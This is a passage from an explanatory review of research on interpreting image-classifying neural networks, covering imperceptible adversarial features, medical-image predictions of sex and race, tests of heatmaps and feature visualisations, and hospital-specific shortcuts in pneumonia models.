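Suppose small changes to an image can shift any feature by at most 0.1. A feature that is 1 for cats and -1 for dogs is robust, because the worst change leaves it at 0.9 or -0.9. A feature that is 0.05 for cats and -0.05 for dogs also separates them perfectly, but an adversary can reverse its sign. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor the first feature over the second.

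### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful features of the second kind. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a simplified version of ImageNet:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They assigned a new class to each training photograph. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that every photograph from one class got the same new class.
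3. They altered each photograph imperceptibly until the network classified it as the new class.
4. They relabelled the photograph with that class.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled photographs alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Suppose that the fixed rule turns birds into cats. Every training image labelled "cat" then looks like a bird to a person. Someone who learned the meaning of "cat" from these images would call birds cats, and would get nearly everything in the final test wrong. The new networks did far better than that:

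| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary simplified ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The new network could have learned to recognise real cats only from the imperceptible alterations to its training images. Those alterations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats and helps identify them.

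This is strong evidence that some predictive features are imperceptible to people, and that ordinary training finds them. In the experiment, these features were enough for moderate accuracy when the visible ones were useless or misleading. The experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's 95.3% accuracy depends on them, because that network could also use the visible features.

### What the critics answered

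Gabriel Goh of OpenAI suspected that some visible features had leaked into the alterations. An alteration towards "cat" might include a picture of a cat too faint for a person to notice. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the version with random labels, so leakage accounts for at least part of that result. On the version with the fixed rule it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the second result is better supported, and that imperceptible features plausibly explain most of it.

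Preetum Nakkiran, then at Harvard and OpenAI, showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He altered images so that one network got them wrong while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still got them right. These alterations almost never fooled a newly trained network. With the first type of limit he tested, the new network gave the intended wrong label 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. A network trained on the altered images with the intended wrong labels was only 2.5% accurate on ordinary photographs, because it had learned to match the visible features to the wrong labels, as a person would.

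Even with the standard method, Nakkiran's repetition of the experiment gave weaker results than the original. With the same type of limit on the alterations, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of ordinary test images and the label that the fixed rule would assign for 40.4%. Both the alterations and the images' visible content influenced the network, but the visible content had more influence. With a different type of limit, correct labels were more common, at 33.2% compared with 27.3%.

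In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their explanation, because the alterations that fooled no other network were also the ones a new network learned nothing from. If two networks learn the same imperceptible feature, an alteration to that feature should fool both of them. Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network was merely copying the first one's behaviour through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had meant just this copying of features, and that a network that copied useless behaviour would do badly on the test. This seems right, because the test images came with their true labels, so the first network's behaviour could help only if it matched something in the photographs.

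Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used similar data to train networks in other ways, for example by having them fill in missing parts of an image. They compared four training methods on CIFAR-10. In the worst case, data containing only the robust features gave 79% of the performance that ordinary images gave, and data containing only the imperceptible features gave 31%. They conclude that the imperceptible features are shortcuts peculiar to learning from labels, which is a reason to doubt that these features capture anything deep about cats. But medical networks usually learn from labels too, so such features can still affect their answers.

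Later research has mostly refined these findings. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling result and compared the two kinds of adversarial example. When they cropped, rotated or recoloured the images slightly, about 86% of the bug-like examples returned to their correct label, while about 95% of those made by the standard method kept the wrong one. The bugs are therefore more fragile than the features, although the researchers think real examples lie on a spectrum between the two.

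In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suspect a different cause, superposition, in which features share units and so overlap. An adversary can activate many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a strong false activation of another feature. The alteration would then look like noise because it mixes parts of many features, but a person might still be able to recognise each feature alone. That would make this explanation more encouraging for people who want to understand networks. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis could make adversarial examples more or less effective by controlling the overlap. They couldn't do this in a full-sized network, and they say there is still no consensus on the cause.

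People may also perceive more than researchers assume. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most of the images. However, many of the images had obvious patterns, so the experiments provide little evidence about alterations that nobody can see.

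Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on imperceptible features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Methods that force an explanation to look natural would hide some of what the network uses. This is a serious problem for a complete explanation, but a partial one could still describe the visible features faithfully if it also reported how much of the score it left out. Developers can also make a network rely less on imperceptible features by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Gorton and Lewis note that the units of such networks are much easier to interpret, but that this training takes more computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

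### Sex from a photograph of the retina

In medicine, networks have sometimes found useful features that experts had never noticed. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks to predict the risk of heart disease, using photographs of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, published in a journal in 2018) reports that the networks could estimate a patient's age to within 3.26 years on average. They could also tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye specialists hadn't known that a photograph of the retina showed a person's sex.

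Poplin and colleagues found that the networks used different parts of the eye, such as the blood vessels or the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), for different predictions. Like any heatmap, theirs showed which locations the networks used but not what was different there.

Edward Korot and colleagues (2021) then tried to find the signal. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, they trained a network that was 86.5% accurate on images from the same source as its training images and 78.6% accurate on images from an eye hospital. At the hospital, it was correct for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit that provides the sharpest vision. They took this as a sign that the network used the area around the fovea.

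Philipp Berens's group in Tübingen reported in *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets* (2021) that a BagNet was about as accurate as a standard network, so the signal can't lie only in the overall layout of the retina. Most of the evidence for "male" came from patches at the optic disc, and most of the evidence for "female" came from the macula, the area around the fovea.

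The evidence suggests that a network has to learn new features to predict sex well from retinal images. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), the researchers retrained only the last layers of a network. Its AUC for sex was about 0.67, far below Poplin's 0.97. This evidence is weak because the two studies used different data.

The most successful search combined heatmaps and similar pictures with ordinary measurement. Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of the retina, then used such pictures to form 14 guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ. They measured each supposed difference in a separate set of photographs, and nine held up. Five of those held up again in a third set. Men's retinas had longer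 blood vessels, more branches, more branching points, greater vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

Delavari and colleagues then taught these signs to 26 eye specialists, who had done no better than chance before the training and did significantly better afterwards. Tyka had worried that knowledge would end up in the network rather than in people, but here the specialists learned some of it. The study doesn't prove that the network used those five differences, since the network may have used others that go along with them. But the differences are real either way, because the researchers measured them without the network.

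### Recorded race from X-rays

Researchers have had less success finding the features that networks use to predict race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists don't know how to do. Self-reported race is a social category, not a measurement of the body. Judy Gichoya led the version that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2022. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms, and performance held up on data from other hospitals.

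The researchers tested several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | AUC 0.55 |
| Different rates of disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | AUC 0.61 |
| Differences in breast density | Predict race from density alone | AUC 0.61 |
| Differences in bone density | Remove the brightest detail, where bone shows | AUC for Black patients still at least 0.94 |

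They also covered or isolated parts of the images and found that no single region of the body accounted for the result. When they filtered out all the coarse structure, people could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray, but the network could still predict race. A feature that remains after this filtering may well be as hard to see as the ones Ilyas and colleagues found.

These tests make each explanation unlikely to be the whole answer, but they don't rule out untested explanations or a combination of the tested ones. Several weak clues that each give an AUC of 0.6 could add up to a strong one if they were largely independent.

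In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), Grant Duffy and colleagues found signs of such a mixture in ultrasound videos of the heart. Their AUCs for race were only 0.63 to 0.71, and ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 when they changed the mix of ages and sexes in the training data. The network was apparently inferring race partly from age and sex, which differed between the groups. This doesn't explain the much higher figures for X-rays, but it shows that a network can appear to detect one trait when it is detecting others correlated with it.

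In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, William Lotter (2024) found that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays affected networks' predictions of race. Some of these settings differed between racial groups in the original data, so part of the signal the networks use to predict race may come from how hospitals make the images rather than from patients' bodies. That part would resemble the hospital markings that other X-ray networks use as shortcuts. Lotter's results explain only part of the signal and don't identify the rest.

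### Whether an unexplained prediction is knowledge

Suppose Poplin's network correctly classifies a retina as a man's. On Durán and Jongsma's reliabilist view, a doctor who trusts the answer can know that the patient is a man without knowing which feature the network used.

Korot's results are a real example of the generality problem. A doctor whose patient has a diseased fovea should judge the network by its lower accuracy for such eyes, which nobody knew about until the researchers made the comparison.

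Knowing that something is true also differs from understanding why it is true. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher of science Emily Sullivan denies that a model's opacity is the main obstacle to understanding the world with it. She first points out that scientists already learn from programs without knowing how every part works. A person can use a program that computes factorials without knowing whether it uses a loop or calls itself repeatedly. Similarly, without reading the code of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people can learn from it that neighbourhoods can become divided even if each resident only mildly prefers similar neighbours.

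Sullivan argues that the limits on understanding come from "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies skin lesions. Doctors already have a great deal of evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding of that connection. The other guesses people's sexual orientation from photos of their faces. Its designers suggested that it had detected a biological connection, but it might equally have picked up differences in grooming or in how people pose for dating-site photos. Looking inside the second network wouldn't settle which theory of sexual orientation is right, because that would take separate evidence about faces and people.

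Her argument fits the X-ray case well. Even a perfect map of the pixels that reveal race wouldn't show whether the pattern came from patients' bodies, their medical care or the X-ray machine's settings. A high AUC wouldn't show this either, because all three could produce the same AUC. Lotter made progress on the question by studying how the images were made.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart disagree with her in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022). They say her claim depends on what "understanding" means. In a weak sense, people understand a phenomenon better once they learn that one thing can predict another, and they can learn this from an opaque network. In a stronger sense, understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it, and they argue that people's poor understanding of the network makes this harder. A doctor who learns from Poplin's network that the retina reveals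 a person's sex has learned a new fact, but can't explain it.

Sullivan could reply that the doctor lacks evidence about eyes, not about the network. That is true, but it doesn't explain how researchers would know which evidence to collect. Retinas can differ in countless ways, and eye specialists had studied them for well over a century without noticing these differences between men and women. Delavari and colleagues got their guesses from pictures of the network, then needed independent measurements to find out which were right. Sullivan's account describes testing the guesses better than it describes forming them. Doctors would probably need such pictures and independent measurements before they could tell the woman in Vedaldi's mammogram example, whose tissue looks healthy, what the network had found.

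## Do the pictures and heatmaps show what the network uses?

A developer in a hurry might skip measurements like those Delavari and colleagues made, and treat a clear picture or heatmap as evidence of what the network uses. Researchers have tested whether this is safe, mostly by setting up cases where they already know the right answer.

### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

The best-known success for heatmaps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very well on test images. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses no neural network and summarises hand-designed measurements of many small patches as one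 long list of numbers.

The researchers made heatmaps for both models by dividing each model's score among its parts, step by step, back to the pixels. For the convolutional network, the brightest area was the horse and its rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, it was the lower left corner, which had a small tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

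Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested their suspicion. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's answer but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This is about as strong as heatmap evidence gets, because the heatmap suggested a specific fault and an experiment confirmed it.

The convolutional network in this comparison did not rely on the tag, but another may have. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG-16 network trained on the same collection. Its heatmap for a horse photograph also gave the tag high relevance.

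Lapuschkin and colleagues found one of their network's shortcuts by looking at heatmaps, but they missed another in the same study, although they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers discovered this only with a program that groups similar heatmaps across a whole collection. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed considerably.

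### Scrambling the network

A heatmap may look convincing because it follows the outlines in the photograph, regardless of how the network uses them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the first test, the researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, until all the weights are random. They make a new heatmap after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a heatmap that explained why the trained network classified an image as a junco should change a great deal.

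In the second test, the researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Its answers for new images are no better than guesses. If its heatmaps still resemble those of a properly trained network, they can't explain anything about how images relate to their labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the first test on a large ImageNet network, which they scrambled in 17 steps. They ran both tests on smaller networks that classify images of digits and clothing.

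| Method | What happened to the heatmap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed when the weights were random, and still highlighted the digit after training on shuffled labels | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change when the weights were random | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | Still looked similar, but positive and negative credits no longer matched | Mixed |

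Guided Grad-CAM is the combined method that produced the picture of a tiger cat's stripes, ears and eyes. The result is a reason to distrust such detail, because similar detail can appear when the network has learned nothing.

Integrated gradients had mixed results because it assigns no credit to pixels that match the baseline. With a black baseline, the shape of a white digit on a black background appears in the heatmap even if the gradients are random. Someone who looks only at the size of each pixel's credit, and ignores its sign, could easily mistake the heatmap for a real explanation.

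### Why a heatmap can resemble an edge detector

The heatmaps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a fixed program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or any training. People expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's outline, so they can mistake an edge detector's picture for an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance to convolution itself. Take a network with a single filter, whose weights are 2, -3 and 2, and let its score be the sum of the rectified outputs along a row of pixels:

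10, 10, 10, 10, 30, 30, 30, 30

The unit is active everywhere except at the first pixel with value 30, where the weighted sum is 20 - 90 + 60 = -10. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 4 for that pixel and either 1 or -1 for the others. A heatmap that drops the minus signs would therefore mark the edge, even though the weights were chosen without regard to edges, birds or anything else.

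In an area of uniform brightness, neighbouring units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. At an edge, the gradient changes. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, though plain gradients passed their tests on the large network.

### The test depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a faithful method can fail the first test. If an image contains only a digit, the correct heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit. A network with random weights also responds to the digit, because the image contains nothing else, so the two heatmaps will look alike even if the method is faithful.

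The researchers designed tasks in which the correct heatmap should differ from the one for a random network. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained a network to name the object from one group of classes, which included espresso, and to ignore the other object. Its accuracy was about 77%. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network had random weights, but only the espresso when it had the trained weights. The method did equally well when the researchers added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit.

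This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. The result doesn't make the method trustworthy for ordinary photographs, where it gave nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" and "boxer". Yona and Greenfeld also tested only random weights, not shuffled labels. They don't claim that guided backpropagation is reliable, but conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. That is also a problem for the methods that passed, because passing shows only that a heatmap depends on the network in some way, and it could still highlight the wrong things.

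Another common test adds slight noise to an image and checks whether the heatmap stays the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that this test partly measures the network's weaknesses rather than the heatmap's. In one of their examples, slight noise made the network misclassify about half of the altered images. A heatmap that changed along with the network's answer might still have accurately shown what the network used.

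A more demanding test deletes the highlighted area and measures how far the network's score falls. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) compared this fall with the fall from deleting random areas. Their detector of AI-generated photographs was built on a transformer, not a convolutional network. An early version called 96 out of 100 edited photographs real, and none of its heatmaps beat random deletion. For the final version, 12 of 17 maps beat random deletion on edited photographs and 8 did on fully generated ones. Methods that alter parts of the image did best. No variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage, although Grad-CAM had passed the 2018 tests. The results also depended on the detector, so it is risky to choose a method from a ranking based on someone else's network.

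### Networks with a known fault

The most practical test is to build a network with a fault and see whether an explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a false cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes switched its answer to the cued class more than 85% of the time. In a sound network, this happened less than 10% of the time.

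When the researchers showed a faulty network an image with the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted the tag, but they often did so for a sound network too. The table gives the similarity between each heatmap and an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image.

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
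|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the gradient map matched the ideal slightly better when the network was ignoring the tag. A developer who saw a bright tag on one of these heatmaps would have had little reason to think the network was using it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

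These comparisons also assume that the developer has an image with the tag in it, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. Adebayo and colleagues found that when the images didn't contain the tag or the stripes, the methods did not reveal that a network relied on them.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible false cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV results, the training images that most influenced the answer, or only the network's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that somebody has named in advance.

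| Median rating of the faulty network | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the faulty network without a warning. Among those who had been warned, only the people using TCAV rejected it, and TCAV had tested the false cue by name. The heatmaps were therefore of limited help even to people who knew what kind of fault to look for.

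### Twelve planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its ImageNet training images. Patches triggered four of the faults. For example, a smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Styles triggered another four, so the network labelled an image redrawn with the texture of elephant skin "ice cream". Ordinary objects triggered the last four, and a photograph containing a fork was labelled "cicada" 31% of the time.

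Casper and colleagues first tested 16 heatmap methods on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained one of the patches. They measured how closely each heatmap matched the patch's location and used an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus had introduced ten years earlier, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it modestly on average. The test probably suited occlusion, because each fault depended on a single patch. They warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

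In the harder version, people saw no images with the trigger. Nine methods, including several kinds of feature visualisation, had to generate pictures of it from the network alone. For each method, a separate group of 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people chose correctly less than half the time, and no method worked for the styles. People did best when shown the pictures from all nine methods, though the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

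Pictures of the output unit for the affected class helped more than pictures of units inside the network. Casper and colleagues think that a trigger usually involves several inner units at once, and that many of the pictures showed things unrelated to the fault. This makes it harder to find faults by examining a network unit by unit.

The benchmark has only 12 faults, so a poor score doesn't prove that a method is useless. But real faults may be harder to find, because networks tend to learn planted faults very strongly, and a developer doesn't normally have a list of eight options that includes the right answer.

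### The same credit for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that one popular group of methods has a more basic limit than these failures, which better heatmaps might fix. The group includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change.

Their argument is easiest to see with a single input. Both methods are "complete", meaning that the credits add up to the whole change in output from the baseline. A single input must therefore get all of it. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, and compare two functions:

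- Function A equals the input, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 2.
- Function B rises from 0 to 3 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 2 as the input goes from 1 to 2, and continues to fall beyond that.

The input gets a credit of 2 in both cases, but a slightly larger input would raise the output of A and lower the output of B, so a person can't tell from the credit which will happen. If a third function rose to 1 and came back to 0, the input would get a credit of 0, even though changing it slightly would change the output.

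The theorem extends this to many inputs under the following assumptions:

- The method is complete.
- The method is also "linear". If the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, every pixel gets the credit that its own function would give it.
- The possible networks are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the image with different behaviour further away. Networks with rectification generally are.
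- The baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about, as a black image usually does.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the credits is guaranteed to do better than guessing at telling whether increasing a feature would raise the score, or whether changing it would affect the score at all. Such a guarantee would have to hold for every network in the class. The credits might be much more reliable for a particular trained network, but a user would need to know something more about that network to rely on them.

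Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real convolutional networks, trained on small images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. When they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, integrated gradients and SHAP predicted how the network's score would respond about as well as guessing would. So did plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover and which must be right for small enough changes. Single pixels are a harsh test, since people usually look at whole areas of a heatmap. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but these experiments don't show how often the methods fail for a group as large as a hospital tag.

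### Predicting what a unit responds to

Feature visualisations need a different test because they describe a unit rather than a decision. If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method help people predict what activates a unit in InceptionV1. They showed people either synthetic images or ordinary photographs, some that activated the unit very strongly and some very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. People were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing photographs. Guessing would give 50%. They also answered nearly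 four seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than people with no experience of such networks.

So the synthetic images contained useful information, but photographs, the simpler alternative, contained more. The test favored photographs because its question was also about photographs. That seems fair, since a network in use has to classify photographs too.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images show what causes a unit's response better than photographs do. Supporters of synthetic images had expected this because the images are meant to isolate the cause, which photographs often can't do. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. People had to choose the copy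 that still activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time with no other images to guide them, about 67% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs or a mixture. The synthetic images helped a little, but there was no sign that they helped more than photographs.

Clear pictures can even be unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues built circuits into networks that made feature visualisation produce arbitrary pictures, while the networks processed photographs as before. This is possible because synthetic images differ from photographs, so a network can treat the two differently. The researchers found that networks without such circuits also process the two very differently. They proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.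 This problem affects the account of the curve detectors less because Cammarata and colleagues also used photographs, drawn curves and the weights.

### Whether newer models are easier to interpret

Better networks do not necessarily learn features that people find easier to recognise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on nine vision models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved people's predictions, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

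*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in that test. The study replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about what the unit detects, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. In the original study, people had been right 83% of the time for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer. The transformer did better when those scores were compared with the results from the middle-ranked images. The flaw may also have raised the scores in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, which used a similar design.

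Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. People saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and their heatmaps, all for one feature that a sparse autoencoder had found. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people. All six models were vision transformers, so the results may not apply to convolutional networks.

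| Model | Score for clicking in the right place (chance is 50) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train on very large collections so that others can adapt them to many tasks. All four scored below the ordinary model of the same size. The scores had no significant relation to the models' performance on standard vision tasks, but six models are too few to rule out a relation. Features confined to a small part of the image were the easiest to understand.

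People who described features in words were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score for clicking and their descriptions of its features agreed least with one another. This suggests that how clear an explanation seems is not a reliable way to judge it.

### Suggesting a fault and ruling one out

Pictures can still be useful for suggesting where a network might fail, provided someone tests the suggestions. Casper and colleagues also looked for faults that nobody had planted in a ResNet-18. Their program generated synthetic patches that pushed the network towards a wrong answer, then searched about 265,000 real images and pieces of images for ones that the network represented similarly. It pasted the best candidates into new photographs to test whether they fooled the network. They found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make the network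 answer "carton", and that adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle could make it answer "tricycle".

A misleading picture does limited harm in this kind of search, because the experiment will usually expose it. Someone who uses heatmaps to certify that a network has no hidden fault has no experiment to expose a misleading one. People can look through the heatmaps for every class and still miss a fault, as happened with the aeroplane shortcut.

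A developer who suspects a particular fault can test for it without a heatmap by changing the suspected feature and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this could take for a ten-pixel watermark, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. They asked whether changing the pixels by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and would never report one that wasn't there. This would cover only one watermark on one image.

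## Does testing find the faults an explanation would reveal?

Counting a network's mistakes can reveal a shortcut that could harm patients only if the test includes cases where the shortcut fails, and the usual test often doesn't. People who would rely on tested models expect a network that uses such a shortcut to get some answers wrong, so they hope to find its faults without searching for each one separately.

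### Two hospitals and a useless model

Developers normally create a held-out test by setting aside images at random from the same collection as the training images. Anything that accompanies a disease in the training images therefore accompanies it in the test images too.

Suppose that developers pool X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A takes the severe cases, and 300 of its 1,000 patients are ill. At hospital B, 10 of 1,000 are ill. The hospitals use different scanners, and the network learns only to recognise the scanner. It gives every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low one. The developers work out the AUC by comparing each ill patient with each healthy one, counting ties as half. The 310 ill and 1,690 healthy patients make 523,900 pairs:

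| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Ill patient's score is | Pairs credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 297,000 | Higher | 297,000 |
| A | A | 210,000 | The same | 105,000 |
| B | B | 9,900 | The same | 4,950 |
| B | A | 7,000 | Lower | 0 |

The credited pairs total 406,950, which gives an AUC of 0.78. But the network gives every X-ray from the same hospital the same score, so within either hospital it does no better than guessing. Adding more test images from the same two hospitals would only confirm the 0.78. Testing each hospital separately would expose the fault, if the developers had recorded where each X-ray came from.

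### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Something very similar happened with real X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on X-rays from other patients.

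| Test patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The first three rows describe the same network and the same patients. The pooled figure is higher than either of its parts because the network could also use the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at any X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861.

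The difference between 0.931 and 0.815 would matter a great deal in a clinic. When the researchers set the threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network falsely flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

Testing on external data revealed the loss, but Zech and colleagues found its cause by experimenting with the training data. They assembled several groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Each group had a pneumonia rate of 5% overall, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain,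 but the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 doesn't depend on them.

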